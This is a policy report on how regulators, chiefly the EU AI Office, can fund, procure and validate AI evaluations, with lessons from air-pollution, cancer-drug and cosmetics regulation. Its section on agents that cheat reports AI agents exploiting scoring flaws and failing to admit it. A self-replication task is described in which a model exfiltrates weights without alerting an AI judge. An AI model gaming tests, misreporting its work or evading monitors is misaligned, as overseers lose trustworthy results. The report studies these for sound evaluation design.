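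CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that the international network of government evaluators agreed in February 2026 on practices for automated evaluations. Common practices make it easier for one country to use another's results. They would help European regulators more if the members also repeated a common test of each of the Code's risks.

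A regulator with a secret set of questions could, in principle, offer it to AITE as a data provider and save the cost of building a secure system. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, but for now it will accept very few datasets and will favour those that are easy to add and likely to be useful. AITE launched with results from only one model, an unnamed open-source example from autumn 2025, so it is too early to know whether leading companies will submit theirs. Participation is voluntary and results are public, which gives a company that expects a bad score a good reason to stay away. A regulator with legal powers could require companies to take part, but NIST's programme has no such powers.

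### Contamination and secrecy

Tests lose value as people use them. One cause is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) × p

where p is its accuracy on questions it has never seen. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 70% if a quarter of the questions had leaked. On a test of dangerous knowledge with a threshold of 65%, it would wrongly appear to exceed the limit. On a test of safe behaviour, the same error could make an unsafe model look acceptable.

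An organiser can look for contamination by comparing scores on old and new questions. With 200 of each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points, so this comparison would only just detect the gap in this example. The new questions also have to be as difficult as the old ones, which the organiser can check by giving both sets to people or to a model older than the test.

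Secrecy prevents much of this, but outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes or judge whether they measure what the organiser claims. One compromise is to publish each set of questions when it is retired and use a new one for the next round. The organiser should also limit how often a developer can submit a model. Otherwise the developer can learn about a secret test by making small changes to the model and seeing which ones raise the score.

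Public tests have served AI research surprisingly well. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that machine-learning researchers made progress even though they put test data on the internet instead of locking it in a vault, as statisticians recommended. But researchers mostly want to know which model is better, and their ranking survives if contamination raises every score by a similar amount. The same increase could mislead a regulator that compares a score with a fixed threshold. According to Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, CAISI still treats the effect of publishing a benchmark on later testing as an open question.

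### Saturation and renewal

A test becomes saturated when the best models score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. This can happen quickly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

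Keeping the questions secret can't prevent saturation, because models that really improve will reach the top of any fixed test. The organiser has to write harder questions, which costs more each time because fewer people can write them or check the answers. Saturation also matters legally in the EU, because a test on which models already score 98% leaves almost no room for the higher risk tier that the Code of Practice requires.

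Renewing a test makes it harder to compare results over time. If scores fall after the organiser introduces a new test, the models may be worse or the questions may be harder. The 1997 analysis of TREC avoided this problem by running newer systems on the 1992 collection. The organiser of an AI test could keep some old questions secret for the same purpose, and run several models on both versions whenever the questions change.

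Some measurements saturate more slowly. A persuasion trial, for example, measures how far people's views move, and models are still far from changing everyone's mind. The trial needs new participants and topics each year, but its basic method can stay the same.

### Agents that cheat

AI agents can also score highly without doing the task as intended. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI blog post, Hamin and Edelman distinguish agents that find information giving away the answer from agents that exploit a weakness in the scoring. They searched CAISI's past records from three benchmarks and found that a given kind of successful cheating occurred in 0.1% to 4.8% of runs. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

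Even the small cheating rates can matter. If an agent appears to solve 20% of the tasks in a cyber test, and cheating accounts for 4.8 percentage points of that, almost a quarter of its successes are false. The regulator would overestimate the agent's cyber skill. It would also have learned that the agent tends to break rules, which may be worth measuring separately.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In its December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't easily check how it defines or detects cheating. Its figures also can't be compared directly with CAISI's, because the tasks differ.

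Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The British institute, AISI, reports that every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

Secret questions stop an agent from finding published answers, but neither secret nor new questions fix a flawed scoring system. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating clearly what agents may do, closing loopholes in the tasks and reviewing records of the runs, with AI tools to help people search them. A shared programme can split the cost of this work among its participants. It should rescore earlier models whenever it closes a loophole. Otherwise, a newer model could look less capable only because it took a stricter test.

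## Buying evaluations by contract and building them inside government

A regulator that knows which test it wants can pay a supplier to build it or have its own staff build it. Either way, it has more control than with a grant or a prize, because it can reject poor work, keep the questions secret and ask for changes when models improve. It also bears most of the loss if its specification is wrong.

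A contract suits work that the regulator can describe in advance and that several suppliers know how to do. An in-house team is better when the work keeps changing as people learn from it, or when it depends on access that companies grant only to governments. Which option is cheaper also depends on how often the regulator needs the test. Suppose a contractor charges £150,000 for each trial of covert manipulation, including £49,000 for participants, while a three-person team inside the regulator costs £240,000 a year plus the same amount for participants in each trial. The contractor is cheaper for two trials a year (£300,000 against £338,000), but the team is cheaper for three (£387,000 against £450,000).

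### The AI Office's tender

The largest known purchase of evaluations by an AI regulator is the EU AI Office's "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" tender. The Office announced in spring 2025 that it would invite bids for the work, worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Bids were due on 25 August, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reported, and the money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme.

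The tender has six lots, each a separate contract. Five cover types of risk, and their suppliers share a similar list of tasks, which the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* sets out:

1. Hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model (an account of how an AI model could lead to harm), scenarios and thresholds.
2. Build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission".
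3. Fit existing public evaluations into the same framework.
4. Write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments.
5. Carry out complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies.
6. Brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for running many kinds of benchmark, especially those that test AI agents on multi-step tasks.

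Putting the risk model and thresholds first is sensible, since a supplier who starts with a test will tend to choose a threshold that suits it. Using public evaluations should also keep the AI Office from paying to duplicate existing work such as RepliBench. But the same supplier helps choose the thresholds, builds the tests and may later run them, so it has a reason to prefer risks it can measure easily. The AI Office can limit this by making the final decision on each threshold and having someone outside the consortium review it.

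Public announcements confirm the main suppliers for only two lots:

| Lot | Subject | Confirmed suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | No public confirmation found |
| 3 | Loss of control | No public confirmation found |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor for red-teaming; no lead found |
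| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software for evaluating agents | No public confirmation found |

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces a three-year project led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. The consortium is to supply threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios it identifies and assessments of leading models. SecureBio (2026) will contribute existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones where coverage is poor. It will also measure how human experts do on the same tests, so that the office can tell whether a model's score of, say, 40% is alarming.

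According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), the sociotechnical lot runs from January 2026 to late 2028. The consultancy also helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Its tasks include a "technical compliance toolkit", which none of the other announcements mentions.

By early December 2026, none of the suppliers seems to have published a test or a result from this work. Because the new tools are meant to be secret, this is little evidence of how much progress they have made. The AI Office could still publish a list of the quantities it can now measure, with the known error of each measurement, so that outsiders can judge what the €9 million bought.

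The budget is small for the number of subjects it covers. An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million over three years. At €1.15 to the pound, running the 1-point manipulation trial in all 24 official languages would cost about €5.4 million for a single model, more than three times that lot's budget. The manipulation contractors will therefore have to choose a few languages, accept a less sensitive trial or use simulated conversations, which have weaknesses of their own.

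A three-year contract also has to allow for changes in AI, since models can saturate even a hard benchmark in little more than a year. The office can adjust somewhat through the on-request evaluations and regular briefings, but it should probably also reserve part of each budget for tests that nobody could have described in 2025.

### How the British government buys evaluations

AISI has a large technical staff but still contracts out a good deal of work. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from AISI's parent ministry, records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a small research organisation. The ministry had first estimated the value at £2.5 million. Quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. Giving quality the most weight makes sense for a test of dangerous capabilities, because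 a cheap test that misses the danger is worse than no test.

The ministry received 18 bids for that contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. More specialised work attracts less competition. A contract for benchmarking language models in chemistry drew three bids and went to Deloitte, according to *LLM Benchmarking (Chem)* on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. SaferAI, one of the partners in the EU's first lot, holds an AISI contract for which Find a Tender lists a single bid. The government had not invited competitors, saying that for technical reasons nobody else could do the work.

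Government can also pay a contractor to find suppliers. In October 2024 the ministry awarded Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations. The aim was "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). The contract ran until March 2025, overlapping almost exactly with AISI's bounty for tests of autonomous AI, so it may have covered that programme. The notice includes no measure of the quality of the additional evaluations, and a target based on quantity tends to bring in whatever is quickest to build.

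### In-house teams

The AI Security Institute's £66 million a year is roughly 25 times the annual value of the EU tender, though it also pays for research and grants. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how its teams work on cyber misuse. They work with security agencies to identify attacks that could do serious harm, then define the skills a model would need to enable them. They have built more than 80 automated evaluations of these skills, from quick checks to expert-level tasks.

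The institute found that automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. It therefore also uses "expert probing", in which specialists in cybersecurity and AI work with the model to see how far they can get. They record how little human help an agent needs to finish a task. This work favours permanent staff because the specialists improve with practice and need to see secret information about real threats, though a contractor could also do it.

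AISI's autonomous-systems team breaks the broad danger of loss of control into smaller capabilities. Its benchmark for self-replication had 50 tasks when the agenda appeared. One task requires a model to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights while doing legitimate work, without alerting an AI judge. The benchmark was probably an early version of RepliBench, which AISI later published. So in-house tests can be published, although AISI keeps some of its methods secret and leaves its work on chemistry and biology out of the agenda.

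AISI isn't a regulator and can't make a company hand over a model. CAISI, its American counterpart, also depends on voluntary agreements, which companies can let lapse. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A government can't get that access through a contract with an evaluation supplier, and even an excellent test is of limited use if the government first sees the model on release day.

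CAISI also buys tests. SecureBio describes the EU contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI, but does not say how much the CAISI contract was worth.

The AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers but few staff. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether these are extra staff or largely the same team counted differently. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

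The unit has 36 staff and more than 30 providers on the list for its first information requests, or about one person per company. It can't build tests for every risk in the Code, so buying most of them is reasonable, but it needs enough experts of its own to recognise a bad test. A regulator that buys all its evaluation work has to rely on contractors to judge their own quality, and may not learn that a test is flawed until a company's lawyers find the flaw.

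### What secrecy costs

A private test resists contamination, and developers can't tune a model's behaviour to a scoring rule they don't know. But outsiders can't find the test's mistakes.

Those mistakes can be serious. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked questions from the widely used MMLU exam by hand and estimated that 6.5% contain errors. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors. They could check the questions only because the exam was public, and by then researchers had been reporting scores on it for years. A secret virology test with as many errors would make a model with excellent knowledge of viruses look mediocre, and the regulator might never find out.

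Closed review can replace some of this criticism. The Commission tried something close to it in May 2025, when members of an EU network of evaluators reviewed one another's model evaluations at a workshop (Bertuzzi, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, 2025). A regulator could also exchange tests with a foreign institute under a confidentiality agreement. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the AI Office and AISI, recommends common metrics and regular meetings to interpret results, but separate work where confidentiality or differing priorities require it. For secret tests, the two institutes could at least swap a sample of questions for each other's experts to answer.

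The other drawback, which is harder to avoid, is that a private test does little to change what other researchers study. Nobody can cite it, improve it or use it to compare new methods, so a doctoral student who wants to work on covert manipulation gains nothing from knowing that the Commission has a good unpublished trial. TREC's collections spread partly because anyone could publish papers with them. This doesn't matter if the regulator only needs a number. A regulator that also wants researchers to develop the next measurement can publish the protocol and a sample of the questions, as with a contest, and keep the rest secret, although for biological weapons even the protocol may be too dangerous to release.

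### Suppliers who also work for the companies

Few organisations can build these tests, and those that can tend to work for both governments and AI companies. FAR.AI's newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* mentions red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-5, along with work for AISI and a NIST consortium. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used SecureBio's biosecurity benchmark. This isn't improper, and testers who have never worked on a leading model would probably be worse at the job. But it creates the usual conflict of interest, and a supplier's staff may also carry knowledge of a secret test into their next project for the company it was meant to test.

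Governments that rely on the same evaluators also risk missing the same dangers. All three main members of the EU's first consortium also work with British or American institutes. Suppose two governments each have a test with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If the tests are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the same people built both tests with the same assumptions, that figure could be close to 20%, and the second test would add almost no reassurance. A regulator should therefore ask who wrote the other government's test before counting its result as confirmation.

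In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The proposal concerns evaluators whom companies engage to meet their duties, but the office could use the same system to score its own contractors. A further workshop, planned for January 2027, may discuss cooling-off periods and rotation for evaluators who work inside a company, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

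Strict rules would shrink a small market further, and a blanket ban on recent contracts with providers might leave no bidder for the biological lot. Separating the roles would be more practical. A specialist firm with industry clients could write the questions, and government staff or a university with no such clients could choose which ones to use, run the test and score it. The regulator should also own the code and the questions outright, so that it can replace the supplier without starting again.

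### Promising to buy a test that doesn't exist yet

A contract requires the regulator to choose a supplier before anyone has built the test. With an advance purchase commitment, the regulator promises to pay a stated price for any product that meets its specification, whoever builds it. This promise addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has spent money developing a product, a single powerful buyer can insist on a price that barely covers production, and a company that expects this won't develop the product in the first place.

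The best-known example concerns vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion, and the scheme began in 2009. To qualify, a vaccine had to protect against strains responsible for at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region, including three named strains. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met these requirements.

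A manufacturer that signed up promised to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it got a part of the $1.5 billion proportional to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, which entitled each to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose, enough to add to the price of about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each company had promised over the ten years. After that, the company received only the basic price.

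*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines qualified and that more than 150 million children received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The subsidy comes to about $2,100 per life saved, on top of the basic price of the vaccine. That is extremely good value if the commitment caused the vaccinations.

Critics doubt that it was. GSK and Pfizer were already selling pneumococcal vaccines in Europe when they signed in 2010, so the money can't have prompted them to invent the vaccines. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the scheme subsidised two companies that were earning large sums from the same vaccines in rich countries, and that the price was still too high. Kremer and his colleagues reply that the aim was to get factories built and doses delivered, and that the vaccine spread through poor countries faster than one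 against rotavirus, which had no such commitment. They accept that nobody can observe what would have happened without the commitment. Kremer helped develop the idea of these commitments, so he isn't neutral.

The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified only at the end of 2019, at about $2 a dose. Its developers had also received grants from the Gates Foundation through PATH, a health non-profit. So the promise probably helped expand the supply of nearly finished products, but the one real newcomer needed development grants as well.

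### Could a regulator do the same for an evaluation?

The closest equivalent to a dose is one use of the test on one model. A regulator could promise to buy a fixed number of trials, at a fixed price, from whoever meets its specification. If a developer must spend F to create the method, makes a profit of m on each trial and has a probability p of meeting the specification, the number of trials the regulator must promise is

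N = F / (p × m)

Suppose the method costs £100,000 to develop and has a 50% chance of success. Each trial costs £60,000 to run, and the regulator offers £100,000. The profit is £40,000 a trial, so the regulator has to promise five trials, or £500,000 in all, for a developer to expect to break even. Grants would cost the same on average, because the regulator would make two grants of £100,000 for each success and then pay £300,000 to run five trials. But with the promise, the regulator doesn't have to guess which team is best.

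Competition makes the promise more expensive. If two equally good teams try, and split the orders when both succeed, each can expect fewer sales, so the regulator has to promise seven trials to attract them both. But its chance of getting at least one usable method rises from 50% to 75%. The promise would exclude small research groups that can't risk £100,000.

Payment for each use gives a supplier more reason than a prize does to keep its test up to date, because the supplier earns nothing unless the test works on current models. The regulator should decide which models to test, since a supplier paid for each run has an incentive to recommend more runs than are needed.

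The hard part is deciding whether a test meets the specification. Vaccine regulators had decades of experience judging whether a vaccine works. For an AI evaluation, a committee can check the sample size, the error and whether a second laboratory gets the same result. But construct validity takes judgement, so developers will fear the committee might refuse to pay after they have done the work. Developers also have to believe the money will still be there. The vaccine donors signed binding agreements, and the World Bank stood behind the funds. An AI institute whose name and priorities change with the government would need to set the money aside in advance.

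Covert manipulation is a fairly good candidate because the basic method exists and the draft specification already includes an effect size and an acceptable error. Loss of control is a poor candidate because nobody can yet say which combination of measured capabilities and propensities would justify payment. A regulator that promised payment today would either buy something it didn't need or spend years in disputes over why it hadn't paid.

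## What happened in other fields when regulators required or accepted a measurement

A regulator can sometimes get a measurement developed without paying for it, by requiring companies to supply it or accepting it as proof of compliance. This has happened with air pollution, cancer drugs and cosmetics. Governments also funded research in all three fields, so it takes some care to separate the effect of the funding from the effect of people knowing the regulator would use the result.

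### Airborne particles in the United States

In July 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limits on fine particles, which are less than about 2.5 micrometres across and often come from burning fuel. The agency estimated that even partial compliance would prevent 3,300 to 15,600 early deaths a year, at an annual cost of $8.6 billion (Esworthy, 2005, *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards*). Industry put the cost several times higher, and more than 100 plaintiffs sued. Studies had linked particles to deaths, but nobody knew which particles did the harm, how they did it, or how well outdoor monitors reflected what people breathed.

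Congress more than doubled the EPA's budget for particle research in 1998. It also had the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, appoint an independent committee to set priorities and report on progress. The law requires the EPA to review its limits every five years, though the reviews often take longer, so researchers knew that the agency would eventually read their results.

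The committee chose ten topics for their scientific value, their usefulness to decision-makers and their feasibility. Under its long-term plan, annual spending would peak in 2001 and fall to about a quarter of that by 2010. The National Research Council reports that the EPA spent $368 million on particle research and related technical work from 1998 to 2003. The table compares spending on five of the topics with the committee's verdicts in its fourth and final report, *Research Priorities for Airborne Particulate Matter* (National Research Council, 2004).

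| Topic | EPA research spending, 1998–2003 | Progress by 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| How outdoor readings relate to what people breathe | $31 million | Substantial |
| What each source of pollution emits | $33 million | Some advances, but no comprehensive programme |
| Which kinds of particle do the harm | $58 million | Modest |
| How particles injure the body | $44 million | Growing evidence of harm to the heart; mechanisms still uncertain |
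| Statistical methods and measurement error | $6 million | New methods, but also a serious error in applying one |

The best-funded topic made only modest progress. Researchers had studied the particles that interested them, and the committee found "a diffuse assemblage of evidence with little convergence". It recommended a more coordinated programme alongside projects that scientists proposed themselves. The clearest success was a check on an existing measurement. Studies that followed individuals over time found that outdoor particle levels strongly influenced variation in people's own exposure, which supported using outdoor monitors in health research.

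The cheapest of the five topics turned out to be important because, after the committee's third report, researchers found a problem in how they had used a popular statistics package to analyze data on daily deaths and hospital admissions. They had to redo several major studies, and the estimated effects of particles came out somewhat lower.

The committee's assessment had limits. It mostly assessed whether research was under way. The EPA's review was running so late that the committee couldn't tell whether the new findings had influenced it. The committee also declined to evaluate the five EPA-funded research centres because some of its members worked with them.

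### The Six Cities reanalysis

Two studies that linked fine particles with higher mortality caused most of the argument over the 1997 limits. The Six Cities study had followed just over 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years, and the other had tracked more than 550,000 people in 154 cities. Critics wanted to see the data, but the researchers feared that releasing them would violate the participants' privacy.

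The researchers instead gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle makers fund jointly. According to Esworthy, the institute appointed a panel of nine experts, who chose a team of 30 epidemiologists and statisticians. The team first reproduced the results using the original data and methods. It then tried other statistical models and variables, and on the whole, the link with mortality held. Eight other experts reviewed the work, which the institute completed in 2000.

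Two years later, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the EPA had to obtain and publish the data behind the studies it used. The reanalysis therefore gave critics a check they had no legal right to. It also protected the participants' privacy, and neither side could easily dismiss the result because both had funded the institute.

### Money or regulatory use?

Congress's money clearly increased the amount of particle research, but some of it would have happened anyway. The Health Effects Institute had started its own programme in 1994, three years before the limits.

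The prospect of regulation gave others a reason to fund research. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, spent $30.1 million on particle research from 1998 to 2002, presumably because the next limits would affect its members' costs, though it may have funded such research before 1997 too. The evidence that regulatory use prompted the spending is stronger for the Six Cities reanalysis, since few people would pay a team of 30 to repeat a study that no rule depended on.

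Emissions data lagged even though the EPA spent $33 million on them and states needed them to write their plans for meeting the limits. By 2004, nobody had organised a comprehensive programme.

### Early measures in cancer trials

Companies usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. If most patients survive for many years, the trial takes many years too, and uses up much of the drug's 20-year patent. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. A company paid for a three-year trial of a drug for cancer that had spread. The National Cancer Institute, a government body, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

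The same pattern appears across American cancer research from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive for five years. About 6,000 trials enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

These numbers alone don't show that long trials deter companies, because early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at blood cancers such as leukaemia. For these, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts an early measure, a "complete response" in the patient's blood counts and bone marrow, which doctors can observe long before they know how long patients will live. In a sample of 39 drug approvals, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on an early measure, compared with 53% of the others.

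The researchers estimated a model of the form

expected trials = exp(α + δ × survival + γ × blood cancer + β × survival × blood cancer)

where survival is the share of patients alive after five years, and "blood cancer" is 1 for blood cancers and 0 for the rest. They estimated δ at −1.12, γ at −0.08 and β at 2.27. For other cancers, each 10-point rise in survival therefore goes with about 11% fewer trials. For blood cancers, it goes with about 12% more.

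The estimate of γ is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so blood cancers attract about as many trials as other cancers when patients die quickly and trials are short anyway. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have more trials at every level of survival. At 70% survival, the model predicts about 4.5 times as many trials for blood cancers as for others, or about three times as many after an adjustment for the years of life lost to each cancer. A model of this form can exaggerate differences at high survival rates, but the early measure seems to have attracted research.

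This is the best evidence in the three cases that regulatory acceptance has an effect on its own, because the comparison doesn't depend on a new research budget. Public money had a separate effect. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and private trials fell by a further 4.4%. Every trial with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years was publicly funded, except for six whose dates were probably typing errors.

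By the time of the study, the FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Two, including tamoxifen for breast cancer, depended mainly on publicly funded trials. The other four depended on early measures. Trials of the cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

Publicly funded research can also produce measures that companies later use. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Later trials helped confirm this, and the FDA then accepted both as early measures of whether a heart drug works. No company had much reason to pay for the study, because competitors would have benefited too.

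### When an early measure misleads

Complete response in blood cancer had decades of evidence behind it. Regulators have also accepted weaker measures, such as the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%. A drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug based on an early measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) describes a study of 46 such approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without a demonstrated benefit.

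AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that companies had withdrawn another 22%, and that trials for the remaining 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA did get faster at dealing with failures, with the time to withdraw a drug that lacked a benefit falling from 9.9 years to 3.6 during those five years.

Other reviews are similarly discouraging. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* counted 102 confirmatory trials, of which 34 found a significant change in survival. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, only 14 found a significant result. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial.

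The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a study that found 67% of cancer approvals from 2008 to 2012 relied on an early measure. After 4.5 years on the market, most of those drugs either had failed to extend life or had an unknown effect on survival.

Companies will invest in whatever measure the regulator accepts, valid or not, and have little reason to check it once they can sell the product. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

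### Replacing animal tests for cosmetics in Europe

Europe went further and banned animal testing of cosmetics before the alternatives were ready. A 1993 law would have stopped the sale of cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients from 1998, provided that alternatives existed by then. Too few did, so legislators postponed the ban to 2000 and then to 2002. A 2003 law set dates that applied whether or not alternatives existed. It banned animal tests of ingredients, and the sale of products tested that way, from March 2009. Companies got until March 2013 for the most complicated effects, including damage from repeated use and harm to reproduction.

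The European Commission set up a public body, ECVAM, in 1991 to check alternatives to animal tests. In a typical validation study, several laboratories test the same chemicals without knowing what they are. ECVAM then compares the laboratories' results with one another and with existing data, mostly from animals, and a scientific committee decides whether to endorse the test. Companies that sell worldwide also want approval from the OECD, because its member countries accept data from tests that follow its guidelines.

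| Test | ECVAM's endorsement | OECD guideline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether light makes a chemical toxic to cells | 1997 | 2004 | 7 years |
| Whether a chemical burns laboratory-grown human skin | 1998 | 2004 | 6 years |
| Whether it irritates laboratory-grown human skin | 2007 | 2010 | 3 years |
| Whether it reacts with proteins in a way that can cause skin allergy | 2013 | 2015 | 2 years |

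The EU accepted the first two tests for its own purposes in 2000. The gaps exclude the years scientists spent developing each test and running the validation study. A single test was not always enough. A company that wanted to predict skin allergies without animals needed several, and the OECD did not adopt rules for combining the results until 2021.

In the early 1990s, 37 laboratories tried nine alternatives to the rabbit eye test on 60 substances, and none could replace it. Part of the difficulty was that rabbit results vary a good deal between laboratories, so a new test couldn't agree closely with them.

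The Commission reported that it had spent about €238 million on alternatives to animal testing between 2007 and 2011. From 2011 it also split the cost of a €50 million research programme on the effects of repeated exposure with the cosmetics industry, which probably paid its half because of the 2013 deadline. Yet no full replacement for the animal tests of repeated exposure was ready by 2013, or when the programme ended in 2015. The skin tests succeeded because the biology was simpler, and L'Oréal had been growing human skin in the laboratory since before the 1993 law. A deadline and a large budget could speed up work on a problem that scientists roughly knew how to solve, but they were not enough to solve the other problems.

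It is harder to say which of the two did more for the skin tests. The gap between endorsement and an OECD guideline shrank as the deadlines approached, which suggests that the ban put pressure on regulators as well as companies. But regulators had also gained experience with such tests by then.

The ban went ahead in 2013 anyway. Companies could still use familiar ingredients, or argue that a new one resembled a chemical with known effects, but they had fewer ways to show that a truly new ingredient was safe. Other laws also conflicted with the ban. China still required animal tests for imported cosmetics at the time, so a company could not easily sell the same new product in both places. In 2023 an EU court confirmed that the EU's general chemicals law could require animal tests even for an ingredient used only in cosmetics.

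### What the AI equivalents would be

The EU has already accepted something like an early measure for AI in the lightweight benchmarks that help decide whether a company can skip outside evaluators for a risk. The cancer evidence suggests that companies will invest in those benchmarks whether or not they predict harm, so the AI Office should find out whether the benchmarks predict harm before relying on them.

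The office could run such a check for covert manipulation. It would test the same models in simulated chats (the early measure) and in the eight-week trial with people (in place of survival), then see whether the rankings agree. For ten models, participants in the draft trial would cost about £270,000 if all the models shared one control group. Cancer researchers can check an early measure on thousands of patients, and ten models are very few by comparison. A correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the simulated chats might predict the trial results very well or not at all.

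A public committee like the one on particles would also be useful for reporting each year which measurements in the Code had improved and which had not. The AI Office's €9 million tender pays for new tests, but nobody outside the office seems to have the job of reporting on their progress. The committee's members should not hold contracts under the tender, or they may have to stay silent about the largest projects, as the particle committee did about its research centres.

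The Health Effects Institute offers a way to handle disputed company studies. Suppose a company reports that its model barely changes users' opinions, and critics don't believe it. The company could give the participants' data to an institute funded jointly by the Commission and AI companies, and the institute could choose a team to repeat the analysis. But reanalysis would not reveal a bad experiment, because the team could reproduce the result even if the company had tested the wrong version of the model.

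AI has no close equivalent of ECVAM, the official body that decides whether a test is good enough for regulators to rely on. The Commission could build on the work of its Joint Research Centre, which includes ECVAM and has published work on AI safety benchmarks. The centre could ask several laboratories to run the same evaluation on the same model, then compare their results before the AI Office accepts the evaluation as evidence.

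The blood cancer measure attracted research because companies knew the FDA would accept it. To attract research in the same way, the EU AI Office would have to decide what it will accept. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. This would help the office compare companies' reports, but test developers still wouldn't know which choices the office preferred.

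### The AI Office's requirements for external evaluators

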